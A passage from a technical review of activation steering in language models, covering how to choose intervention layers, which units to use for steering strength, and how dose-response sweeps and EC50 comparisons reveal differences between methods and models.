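The most effective layer found by search often differs from the one that relative depth predicts. In a study of capability loss discussed in a later section, Raj selected layers at depths of 0.35–0.52 in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but 0.63–0.70 in Qwen2.5 7B. Layer 13 of the Llama model falls well within the first range. The formula matches it to layer 11 in Qwen, but the search chose layers 17–19, at least six layers later. A researcher who steered Qwen at layer 11 might conclude that it resists steering.

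Raj's search first tested every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1. It then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one and chose the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. The best layer for suppression alone could be different, since much of the combined effect may come from strengthening the trait.

A trait may also have more than one suitable layer. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) measured how clearly each layer in 35 models separated texts with opposite values of seven concepts, such as certainty and sentiment. Separation often peaked at several depths. Removing a concept's direction worked about equally well at many layers in some models, but the choice of layer mattered in others. Henry predicted that the middle of a peak's region would be the best place to intervene, but this prediction failed. Henry has withdrawn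 some of the first version's claims in the current version of the preprint, and the tests measured changes in activations rather than behaviour, so the paper is better evidence for searching many layers than for choosing any particular depth.

Sometimes the available tools limit which layers researchers can use. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can recover from steering while they write. They asked questions such as how to calculate a probability, steered the model toward an unrelated topic, and counted the answers in which it explicitly started over and then did better. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that break activations down into thousands of features. Because training an SAE is expensive, researchers often rely on published ones, which exist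 only for certain layers.

McKenzie and colleagues aimed for a depth of 60%, dividing by L. The table adds δ for comparison.

| Model | Steered layer | Depth as ℓ/L | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 41.3% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59.4% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 61.5% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 61.9% | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 47.8% | 0.49 |

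For Gemma 2 27B, SAEs were available only at layers 10, 22 and 34. McKenzie and colleagues ran all their experiments at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because the model recovered more often there. For Llama 3.3 70B, the SAE came from layer 50, which is close to the target, but they added its directions at layer 33 because this produced clearer recoveries. They acknowledge that choosing layers after seeing favorable results could have introduced bias. However, they settled on layer 33 before their main experiments on switching off features.

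McKenzie and colleagues found that the 70B model recovered in 3.8% of answers and the other four models in fewer than 1%. They also steered the 70B model at the shallowest relative depth, with 46 layers left after layer 33, compared with 12 left after layer 19 in Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that an earlier intervention leaves more layers in which the model can correct for it. Adjusting the strength separately for each feature, so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, doesn't remove this difference in location.

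The layer chosen in Gemma 2 27B favored recovery, so its low recovery rate is more convincing. In the 70B model, a control with vectors computed from Wikipedia articles at layer 33 gave a similar rate (3.6%), which suggests that moving SAE directions from layer 50 to layer 33 didn't create the effect. Neither result shows what the smaller Llama model would do at the same relative depth, layer 13. Even there, it would have only 18 layers left in which to respond, because models with different numbers of layers have different numbers remaining at the same relative depth.

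### Layer and strength interact

A search over layers can also go wrong if it uses only one strength. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score combines the share of answers in the target language with a rating of how well they address the question, and is low if either is low. One of the methods uses a difference-of-means vector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by α.

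In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, α = 1 was enough at early layers, where the score exceeded 80%. Later layers needed larger coefficients, and α = 5 worked best around layer 20. These larger coefficients badly damaged the text at early layers but did little harm at later ones. Which layer looks best therefore depends partly on the coefficient, since a search with α = 1 would favor the early layers and a search with α = 5 would favor those around layer 20.

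The benchmark paper suggests that later layers store language in a more separate form, which steering can change without disturbing much else. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that Llama 3's residual stream tends to grow in norm with depth, so the same α is smaller relative to the stream at later layers.

The layers where information is easiest to read can also differ from those where a small steering coefficient is enough. In the same model, simple classifiers identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, and most of the neurons specific to one language were in layers 24–28. Yet a coefficient of 1 was enough to change the language at much earlier layers. Ranking layers by how clearly they represent a trait can narrow the search for where to steer, but it can't replace testing the intervention itself.

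Unequal access to layers can also distort comparisons between methods. In *CLaS-Bench*, steering with SAE features scored 42.3% on average and the ordinary difference of means scored 84.5%, each at its best settings. But SAEs were available at only five layers (4, 12, 18, 20 and 25). The missing layers may not explain such a large gap, but testing both methods at the same five layers would have shown whether they do.

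### Three ways to choose the layers

Suppose a researcher wants to compare methods in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three policies for matching layers are reasonable, but they lead to different layers and support different claims.

| Policy | Layers in Llama and Qwen | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth | 13 and 11 | An effect, or one method's lead over another, recurs at this depth in both models |
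| Measured layer map | 13 and the Qwen layer most similar to it | Layers that represent the chosen texts alike do, or don't, respond alike |
| Same search for every method and model | Whichever work best, such as one of 11–16 in Llama and one of 17–19 in Qwen | One method beats another after equal tuning |

Using the same relative depth in each model requires no tuning, so researchers can't pick the depth that favors their preferred method. It works well as a first test of whether a result holds in new models. A failure is harder to interpret, because layer 11 may be the wrong layer in Qwen. For the same reason, matching relative depth can't show that one model is harder to change than another.

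A measured map is useful for studying how models work. If layers in two models represent sycophantic and honest answers in similar ways but respond differently to an intervention of the same relative strength, the cause probably lies in the later layers. The map doesn't identify the best layer for suppression, and there is little reason to use it when comparing suppression methods.

For most comparisons of suppression methods, the best policy is to run the same search for every method and model. It is the only one of the three policies that suits methods that act on more than one layer, such as disabling attention heads throughout a model. Each search should use the same candidate layers, the same strengths at each layer and the same selection rule. It should vary layer and strength together, and the final test should use held-out data.

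Even the same procedure can treat models unequally if it counts layers in absolute terms. Raj's window of nine layers covers 28% of a 32-layer model but only 11% of an 80-layer one. Testing every layer instead favors the 80-layer model, because testing more layers makes a high score by luck more likely. Testing the same number of evenly spaced depths in each model avoids both problems. If the best result lies at the edge of the tested range, as it did in the audit of Qwen3 models, the search should continue past that edge.

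Researchers can also compare results across the policies. If a method wins both after a search and at several shared depths, the choice of layer probably didn't decide the comparison. If it wins only after the search, researchers should limit the claim to tuned performance and report the selected layers and strengths.

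## In what unit should intervention strength be measured?

An intervention's reported strength is useful to other researchers only if the unit means the same thing in their models. The raw coefficient doesn't, but researchers can instead measure how long the added vector is relative to the residual stream, how far it turns the stream, how unusual the new activation is, or how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text. Two interventions can match in one of these units and differ in the others.

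### The raw coefficient

Adding αv changes the stream by a vector of length

‖αv‖ = |α| × ‖v‖

If v has length 1, the coefficient is the length of the change. That is enough for comparing added vectors at one layer of one model.

The raw coefficient can be a poor unit for comparing models. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They scaled each direction to length 1 and searched over all layers and a range of coefficients. Llama needed coefficients of 5–25, while Qwen needed 100–250. The two models were about equally steerable at their best settings, where 94% of Llama's sentences and 96% of Qwen's had the intended tense without being incomplete or highly repetitive. A coefficient of 25 is therefore at the top of Llama's range but only a quarter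 of the lowest value that worked well in Qwen.

The best coefficient also tended to rise with depth in both models. Klerings and colleagues link both patterns to the norm of the residual stream, which was generally greater in Qwen and grew from layer to layer. The part of the stream that encoded the original tense grew at about the same rate, so overriding it at a later layer required a longer vector.

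### Relative strength

Relative strength divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the stream at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / E‖h‖

At η = 0.1, the norm of the scaled vector αv is a tenth of the stream's mean norm, E‖h‖. Transferring a setting to another model means keeping η fixed, measuring E‖h‖ in the new model and solving for the coefficient, α = η × E‖h‖ / ‖v‖.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, for example, Shi (2026) steered moral judgments in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct along a direction that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences. The vector had length 1, the coefficient was 60 and the stream's average length at layer 10 was about 430, so η was 60/430, or about 0.14. In a model whose stream has length 50, a coefficient of 7 would give the same relative strength (7/50 = 0.14). For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the matching coefficient was only 2, and Shi reports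 qualitatively similar effects.

Shi attributes the length of 430 to 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and gives 50 as typical of unquantized models. This explanation is doubtful because the Llama model had the same quantization, yet its coefficient of 2 at η = 0.14 implies a stream of length 14. The stream may be longer in Qwen, as Klerings and colleagues found. Shi did not repeat the experiment at full precision, so the coefficient of 7 is an untested conversion. The safest practice is to measure the stream's length in the exact version of the model being steered.

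Relative strength also describes only one addition at one layer. Suppose a researcher adds the same vector at three consecutive layers with η = 0.1 each time. The stream carries each addition forward, so the total could be close to 0.3 by the third layer if the layers in between don't cancel any of it. Steering one layer at η = 0.1 is therefore not the same strength as steering three layers at that value. The total strength also depends on how many tokens are steered.

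### Which tokens belong in the average?

E‖h‖ is an average over tokens, and a few tokens can dominate it. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) used ten collections of text to measure how much the stream's length varies at 75% of the depth of seven models. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of its mean for five of them.

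| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The variation over all prompt tokens is so large in the Llama and Qwen models mainly because of the first token. Many attention heads attend to it when no other token is more relevant, which makes it an "attention sink", and its vector can be far longer than the other tokens' vectors.

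To see how this affects η, suppose a made-up prompt has 100 tokens, the first with a vector of length 5,000 and the other 99 with vectors of length 50. The average length is 99.5, almost twice the length at an ordinary token, and the standard deviation is 495% of the mean, close to the figure for Qwen. An added vector of length 5 then has η = 0.05 relative to the average length, but η = 0.10 relative to the length at every token except the first. If another model has no such outlier, matching the two models at η = 0.05 by average length gives the first model about twice the intended strength at almost every token. Using the median length, 50, avoids this problem.

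Another solution is to scale the vector separately at each token, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does:

h' = h + η‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Every token now receives the same relative strength, and no average is necessary, but the length of the added vector varies by token. In the example, η = 0.1 adds a vector of length 5 at ordinary tokens and one of length 500 at the first token, where a constant vector would have made almost no difference. Since many heads attend to the first token, a large change there could affect the whole text. Researchers who scale by token should leave the first token out or test whether including it matters.

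The choice between a constant vector and a scaled one matters less for instruction-tuned models that receive the vector only during generation. The length varied by 11–21% among generated tokens in these models, so the two are nearly the same intervention. They differ more in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the variation was 89.6%. In either case, the average should cover the same kind of tokens that the intervention will change.

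### Angle

Because blocks in pre-norm models receive only the stream's direction and not its length, another option is to measure how far the intervention turns the stream. If the added vector is at right angles to the stream, the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and the angle φ between the old and new stream is

φ = arctan η

An η of 0.14 turns the stream by 8°, an η of 0.5 by 27°, and an η of 1 by 45°. The angle is nearly proportional to η at low strengths but always stays below 90°. The strengths in the Qwen3 audit span a 16-fold range, from 0.25 to 4, but the corresponding angles span only about a fivefold range, from 14° to 76°.

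Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. A stream that already contains some of the trait is not at right angles to the trait's vector, though. If θ is the angle between them and η is the relative strength at that token, then

tan φ = η sin θ / (1 + η cos θ)

For suppression, η is negative. With θ = 60°, adding a vector half as long as the stream turns the stream by 19°, while subtracting the same vector turns it by 30°. Measured as an angle, a vector of a given length is therefore a stronger intervention when it opposes a trait already present.

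Aparin and Gaintseva set the angle directly. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the stream and the vector before the intervention, and γ the cosine they want afterwards. For a vector of length 1, the coefficient that a token needs is

α = ‖h‖ × (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For a target of γ = 0.3, a token with a stream of length 50 and c = 0 needs α = 15.7. A token with the same stream length but c = 0.1 needs only 10.6, and one with a stream of length 100 and c = 0 needs 31.4. A fixed coefficient therefore can't produce the same angle at all three tokens.

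When the target γ is 0, the formula reduces to α = −c‖h‖, which removes exactly the part of the stream that lies along the vector. Removing a direction is therefore the same as steering every token to a right angle with it.

To test whether direction is what matters, Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the stream. The classifiers did almost as well when every vector had the same length, so that only direction could distinguish them, and were close to chance when they received only the length.

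The stream's length still affected how much damage steering did. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two methods that turn every token to the same angle. One restores the stream's original length after turning it. The other is ordinary addition with the coefficient from the formula, which leaves the stream longer. At γ = 0.7, addition makes a stream 40% longer if it starts at right angles to the vector. The methods performed similarly at low values of γ, but at high values, restoring the length caused a much larger rise in perplexity and a larger drop on MMLU. Making the rotated stream 20% longer than the original at γ = 0.7 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered tasks varied by only about 2.5 points across all the lengths tested.

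Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for information other than the steered concept. A simpler explanation is that later layers keep adding their outputs to the stream, and the same output turns a short vector further than a long one. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that two interventions with the same angle at every token can cause very different amounts of damage, at least when the angle is large. At a γ of 0.7, a vector that starts at a right angle to the steering direction turns by about 44°, more than five times the angle at the relative strength Shi used.

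Matching only the average angle is weaker still. Aparin and Gaintseva tuned two methods that preserve the stream's length, a fixed rotation and a version of addition, until both reached the same average cosine. At high target cosines, the rotation raised perplexity much more than the addition did. The two methods distributed the change differently among tokens, so a study that matches average angles should also report how much the angle varies across tokens.

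### Standard deviations along the direction

An intervention can be small compared with the stream and still produce an activation unlike anything the model normally computes. To measure this, researchers can divide the length of the added vector by how much the stream naturally varies in that direction:

z = ‖αv‖ / σ_v

Here σ_v is the standard deviation, over ordinary text, of v̂·h, the stream's component along the steering vector. A z of 3 means the intervention moves the stream three standard deviations along that vector.

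The same η can mean a different z in models of different width. Imagine that activations are isotropic, which means that they vary equally in all directions, and that they average to zero. With a hidden size of d, the variance is then split evenly among d directions, so the standard deviation along any one of them is about E‖h‖/√d. This gives

z = η√d

At a relative strength of η = 0.1, z is 6.4 standard deviations in a model with a hidden size of 4096 and 9.1 in one with a hidden size of 8192, a 41% larger shift. To match z at 6.4, the wider model would need an η of 0.07.

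Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and their average isn't zero, so a formula based on width can overestimate or underestimate the displacement. Suppose two models each have a hidden size of 4096 and streams of length 50, and we add a vector of length 5 to each. The formula gives a displacement of 6.4 deviations in both. But if the measured σ_v is 0.5 in one and 2 in the other, the true displacements are 10 and 2.5 deviations.

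One can measure σ_v by running the model once over some ordinary text, recording v̂·h at the kind of tokens the intervention will change, and computing the standard deviation. If half the examples show the trait and half don't, the gap between the two groups increases σ_v, so the same vector appears weaker than it would on text without the trait.

The standard deviations also have to be measured along the steering vector. Shi instead checked the stream's individual entries and found that 94.2% of them stayed within three standard deviations of their usual averages at α = 60. This check can't establish Shi's conclusion that the intervention kept the activations within their normal range. In an isotropic model with Qwen's hidden size of 3584, a vector with η = 0.14 that is spread evenly over all the entries would change each entry by only 0.14 standard deviations. Along the vector itself, these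 small changes would add up to a displacement of 8.4 standard deviations, which is highly unusual.

A large z doesn't always mean more damage, however. In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the stream's length and its cosine with the steering vector fixed, and turned the rest of the stream in various directions. Turning it toward directions in which activations vary a lot raised perplexity more than turning it equally far toward random ones, even though the first change was probably smaller in standard deviations. This is probably because the directions with the most variation carry information the model uses, while much of what happens in the others has little effect on later layers. Standard deviations are therefore good for checking whether an activation is unusual, but not for predicting harm.

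### Off-target KL

Length, angle and standard deviations all describe the change to the model's activations. Off-target KL describes what that change does to its predictions on text that has nothing to do with the trait:

D(α) = average of KL(P‖P_α) over unrelated prompts

P and P_α are the next-token distributions without and with the intervention. Because D is computed from the output, it includes all the effects of later layers on the change. It also works for any number of steered layers and tokens.

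Researchers can use D as a unit by choosing a target, such as D = 0.05, and searching for the coefficient that reaches it. If a coefficient of 10 gives 0.08 and a coefficient of 5 gives 0.02, they can try 7.5 and keep narrowing the interval until D is close enough to the target. For weak interventions, D grows roughly with the square of the coefficient, because D is zero when the coefficient is zero and can't be negative. Halving a small coefficient therefore cuts D to about a quarter, which helps researchers make a good first guess at the coefficient they need. At higher strengths this rule no longer holds, and they have to measure D each time.

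A simpler procedure sets a maximum instead of a target. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, steered language models that perform tasks such as finding objects in a simulated house or buying products on a simulated website. They chose the strength from a list of candidates 𝒜 with the rule

α* = max{α ∈ 𝒜 : KL(P‖P_α) ≤ ε}

The rule picks the largest candidate strength that keeps the divergence at or below ε. This adjusts the strength to each model and task and limits how far the intervention can go. In the paper's timing test, the rule added about 130 milliseconds, roughly twice the time the model needed to process the prompt.

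But a cap doesn't guarantee a match. Suppose the candidate strengths are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the divergence cap is 0.1. In one model they give divergences of 0.01, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.50, and in another 0.02, 0.09, 0.30 and 0.90. The rule selects 2 in both, but the second model's predictions have changed more than twice as much. A finer list of candidates, or a search for an exact target, solves this.

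The choice of text matters more. Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence on the model's next token in the task they were steering. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the intervention from overwhelming the model, but it also limits the intended effect. If a model would normally agree with a user's false claim, an intervention that makes it disagree has to change its predictions on that prompt. Capping KL on such prompts could therefore give the lowest strength to the method that suppresses the trait best. Measuring KL on unrelated prompts avoids this conflict.

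Average off-target KL doesn't show how the change is distributed across tokens. An average of 0.05 could mean a slight change at every token, or no change at 99% of tokens and a divergence of 5 at the rest. The second pattern could ruin a calculation or a name while leaving most of the text intact, so researchers should also report a high percentile of per-token KL. Like perplexity, average KL per token isn't fully comparable between models that split text differently, but dividing the total KL by the number of characters reduces this problem.

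Some methods also can't reach a chosen target value of D. An intervention that switches on only when it detects the trait may leave unrelated text untouched at any strength, so its D stays at zero while its effect on the trait grows. Switching off a particular attention head gives only one value of D, so the adjustable method has to match it. If disabling the head gives D = 0.03, the researcher can tune a steering vector until it also gives 0.03, much as *SteerCheck* matched its control vectors.

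### Methods without a shared setting

When a method removes a direction with strength β, the change at each token, as a fraction of the stream's length, is

‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖ = β|c|

where c is again the cosine between the stream and the direction. With β = 1, a token with c = 0.14 receives the same displacement as an addition at η = 0.14. In an isotropic model with a hidden size of 4096, c would typically be about 0.016 on text unrelated to the direction, and full removal would turn the stream by less than 1°. Removal can therefore be a strong intervention where the trait is active and almost no intervention elsewhere.

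In some of their tense-steering tests, Klerings and colleagues added the vector for the new tense and also tried to suppress the original one. Subtracting the original tense's vector with the same coefficient often made steering less successful than addition alone, by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Removing only the component present along that vector's direction mostly avoided the loss. They suspect that the full subtraction changed the stream too much. If the stream has a component of 6 along a direction, subtracting 25 leaves −19, whereas removal leaves zero.

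Rotations have an angle as their setting. Turning the stream by φ without changing its length moves it by

‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖ = 2 sin(φ/2)

A rotation of 8° moves the stream by 0.14 of its length, about the same as an addition at η = 0.14. But this conversion applies to one token. A rotation to a fixed target angle moves each token by a different amount, depending on its starting angle, and some rotations act only within a chosen plane.

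Optimal transport methods convert the activations of one set of texts into those of another. Linear-AcT, one of the methods tested in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, learns a multiplier and an offset for every entry of the stream. Written for one entry i, with an interpolation weight λ,

h'_i = (1 − λ)h_i + λ(a_i h_i + b_i)

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the method applies the full map. How far the activation moves at λ = 0.5 depends on the learned numbers a_i and b_i and on the activation itself. If all the a_i are 1, the method adds a fixed vector and λ acts as its coefficient. Otherwise, no single value of α corresponds to a given λ on every input.

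Using the same list of numbers for all these settings would therefore not match intervention strength, because a weight of 0.5, an angle of 0.5 radians and an η of 0.5 are unrelated quantities. Sweeping each method over its own full range is fairer, but a poor result can still be ambiguous. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Angular Steering, a rotation method, scored 18.1 out of 100 at expressing emotions in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 16.5 without steering and 58.6 for CAA. The gap was similarly wide in the other two models. We can't tell from the scores alone whether rotation is a poor way to induce emotions or the tested angles didn't include one that worked while keeping the text fluent.

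Even without a shared setting, researchers can run each method and measure the average of ‖h' − h‖/‖h‖ on prompts that show the trait and on prompts that don't. This puts additions, removals, rotations and transport maps on one scale. However, it doesn't measure the direction of the change and doesn't extend naturally to methods that change the weights of many layers.

### Choosing a unit

The best unit depends on what differs between the interventions. The table's last column lists the main difference that can remain after matching.

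| Comparison | Unit to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Added vectors at one layer of one model | Length of αv | How strongly later layers respond to each direction |
| Added vectors at different layers or in different models | η, measured at the steered tokens | Angle and standard deviations along the vector |
| Additions and rotations | Angle at each token | Length of the stream afterwards |
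| Models in which the stream varies by different amounts along the vector | Standard deviations along the vector | How much the model uses that direction |
| Different kinds of method, or different numbers of layers | Off-target KL | Which predictions change, and whether the changes do harm |

For a study that adds vectors in several models, η is the most practical unit because it is easy to measure and corrects the largest known problem with raw coefficients. Reporting the angle and the number of standard deviations as well takes almost no extra work, since all three come from the same recorded activations. If the models look equally steerable at equal η but not at equal z, the conclusion depends on the unit, and the study should report that.

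None of these activation-based units can guarantee an equal effect. For a small intervention, the change in a trait score T, such as the log-probability difference between a sycophantic and an honest answer, is approximately

ΔT ≈ η × E‖h‖ × (g·v̂)

where g is the gradient of the score, the direction in which a small change to the stream raises T fastest. Matching η fixes only the first factor. The value of g·v̂ depends on how later layers use the stream and on how well the vector captures the trait, and both can vary between models.

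Even within one model, the same η can have very different effects. At a coefficient of 40, the direction Shi found in Qwen changed the model's preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" by an average of 1.72 on a logarithmic scale. Two random vectors of the same length changed it by 0.78 and 0.64. All three had the same η, about 0.09, and random vectors in a space this large would turn the stream by nearly the same angle. The approximation also fails for larger interventions, because the response no longer grows in proportion to the strength.

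Off-target KL includes the response of later layers, but only on unrelated text. Two methods with the same off-target KL can still suppress the trait by very different amounts, and a comparison of methods is meant to measure that difference.

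## What does a sweep over strengths show that one setting hides?

Even if two methods are matched in one of these units, a test at a single strength doesn't show whether the same method would do better at other strengths. A sweep repeats the test at several strengths. Plotting the trait rate against strength gives a dose-response curve, which shows how much strength a method needs to reduce the trait and how large a reduction it can achieve.

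### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what these curves should look like in a highly simplified language model. The model has no layers. It stores one vector h for each training text and multiplies it by a matrix to get the next-token scores. Steering adds αv to h, where v is a difference of means. They assume that concepts are separate sets of tokens, that each text contains tokens from only one concept, and that each token is more likely after texts of its own concept than after others. They also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities exactly match those in its training data.

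In such a model, steering changes the probability p(z) of a token z to

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(y)e^(αM(y))

where the sum runs over all tokens y. To get M(z), take the token's average log-probability after the texts that show the concept and subtract its average after the texts that don't. M is positive for the concept's own tokens and zero or negative for all others.

As α increases, a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the model's predictions. That average rises with α, so most tokens reach a peak and then become less likely. Suppose a concept has two words, one with M = 3 and a starting probability of 2%, the other with M = 2 and a starting probability of 8%, while all other tokens have M = 0. At α = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the second word's probability is 8%, 31%, 33% and 17%. The concept's total probability keeps rising over the same settings, from 10% to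 52%, 93% and more than 99%, so someone who tracked only the second word would wrongly conclude that steering stops working after α = 2.

The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. Suppression, which uses a negative α, follows the same curve in the opposite direction. The curve is exactly logistic when all the concept's tokens share one value of M and all other tokens share another. Otherwise it may be lopsided, but it never reverses direction. Real models can depart further from this shape, and a later section describes how a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model responds.

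Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived the cost of steering. They measured it as the increase in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on the training data. For small α,

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

where V is the variance of M among the model's predictions, averaged over texts. The formula has no term proportional to α because perfect training leaves the model at the lowest possible loss, where a small change in any direction costs almost nothing. As with off-target KL, halving a small coefficient cuts the cost to about a quarter, but it typically cuts the effect on the trait only by about half. This result applies to the data the model learned from. A benchmark score can change in proportion to α, and may even improve at first.

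At very high strengths, the damage to the model's output levels off. The final normalization in a transformer removes the length of the steered vector, so the output depends on v and no longer on the prompt.

### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven dense transformers, from a one-layer model with 9 million weights to Qwen3 8B. They steered 12 concepts, including sycophancy. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0 in every model, rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, and flattened at high strengths, as predicted.

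The evidence for the S-shaped curve is weaker. At each strength, the team sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but exceptions were common when the team steered early layers or harder concepts such as lying, and the output sometimes became mostly punctuation.

Some exceptions came from how the judge scored answers. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", the measured rate rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted answers with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the early rise. Under the original instructions, the judge also accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a high plateau on these curves doesn't mean the model still wrote usable answers.

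The theory narrows the search for a coefficient on a new model but doesn't supply one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first ruling out strengths at which the text degenerates, then choosing the strength with the largest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit, an approach the next section develops. They also found that the peaks fall at different strengths for different prompts, so a sweep on one prompt gives a poor estimate of the average across prompts.

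### Potency and efficacy

For a suppression method, a common way to summarize an S-shaped curve is the four-parameter logistic:

r(η) = F + (B − F) / (1 + (η/EC50)^s)

Here r is the trait rate at relative strength η, B is the rate without the intervention, F is the floor that the rate approaches at high strengths, and s sets how steeply the rate falls. At η = EC50, the rate is halfway between B and F. The name comes from pharmacology, where EC50 is the concentration of a drug that produces half its maximum effect.

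A method with a low EC50 has high potency because it works at low strength. Efficacy is the largest reduction a method can reach, which is B − F if the model stays usable near the floor.

The EC50 and the floor can favor different methods. Suppose a model shows a trait in 60% of its answers. Method A has an EC50 of 0.10 and a floor of 30%, method B has an EC50 of 0.25 and a floor of 5%, and both have a slope of 2.

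| η | Trait rate with A | Trait rate with B | B's reduction divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54% | 58% | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 45% | 52% | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 34% | 32% | 1.06 |
| 0.50 | 31% | 16% | 1.53 |
| 1.00 | 30% | 8% | 1.74 |

A is more potent, but B has higher efficacy. The curves cross at η = 0.23, so a test at 0.10 would favor A and a test at 0.50 would favor B. Both results would be correct, but only for the strength tested.

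A method can also ruin the model's text before it reaches its fitted floor. If B did so above η = 0.20, its lowest usable rate would be about 39%, while A would already reach 36% at that strength. B's efficacy would then be 21 points instead of 55. Every sweep should therefore measure text quality along with the trait.

### Why one ratio can't explain a difference

A ratio of effects at one strength doesn't show whether two methods differ in potency or in efficacy. At η = 0.10, B has about half of A's effect. A third method, C, with A's EC50 of 0.10 but a floor of 45%, would also have half of A's effect there. But at η = 0.50, B lowers the trait by 44 points and C by only 14. Raising the strength would make B the best of the three, while C would never match A.

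*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) demonstrates this problem with real models. It compares the same steering vector in ordinary chat and in an agent (a model that works through a task in steps and can call tools), rather than comparing suppression methods. In the experiments below, the vector made models refuse requests more often, so the curves rise instead of falling, but the problem of comparing two curves is the same.

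| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 as an agent | Difference | Agent EC50 as a share of chat EC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,319.8 | 1,433.7 | −886.1 | 62% |

These EC50s are raw coefficients. In each model, the fitted plateaus in the two settings differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the settings differed mainly in potency.

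Pinto then divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at each coefficient. As the coefficient increased, this ratio rose from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama and fell from 10.05 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5 7B. Each model would therefore look easier to steer as an agent at some strengths and harder at others. The ratio was 1.00 in Llama at a coefficient of 9 and 1.04 in Qwen2.5 7B at a coefficient of 53. Testing only at those strengths would miss the opposite trends, because both models were already close to their plateaus in both settings.

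The shift in Llama is less certain than the one in Qwen2.5 7B. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 1.27, but the interval included zero when Pinto left out the highest strengths, where the comparison becomes unreliable. Pinto is the study's only author and had an automated AI system run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable. The general argument follows from the shape of the curves and doesn't depend on these measurements.

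### Comparing EC50s across models

The chat EC50 was 4.8 in Llama and about 2,320 in Gemma, a 479-fold difference. The coefficients have different scales in the two models, so this doesn't mean that Gemma is 479 times harder to steer. Pinto divided each EC50 by the length of the model's residual stream, which is similar to converting it to relative strength. That reduced the spread to at most 22-fold, and to less than threefold among the other models when Gemma was excluded. Relative strength removes most of the difference in scale, but researchers still have to measure the EC50 in each model.

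Differences between two EC50s have the same problem. Moving from chat to an agent lowered the EC50 by 886 in Gemma and by 12 in Qwen2.5 7B, which makes the shift in Gemma look 72 times larger. In proportion, the two shifts were almost identical. A logarithm expresses this in one number:

Λ = log(EC50_agent / EC50_chat)

Λ was −0.48 in Gemma and −0.47 in Qwen2.5 7B. Multiplying every coefficient in a model by ten changes both EC50s by the same factor and leaves Λ unchanged.

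The same calculation works for two suppression methods in one model if both strengths are in the same unit. In the example above, B needs 2.5 times the strength of A to reach half its maximum effect, so the log ratio is 0.92. If the stream has length 50 in one model and 200 in another, EC50s of 0.10 and 0.25 correspond to added vectors of length 5 and 12.5 in the first model and 20 and 50 in the second. The difference between the two vector lengths grows from 7.5 to 30, but their ratio stays at 2.5.

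### Which strengths to test

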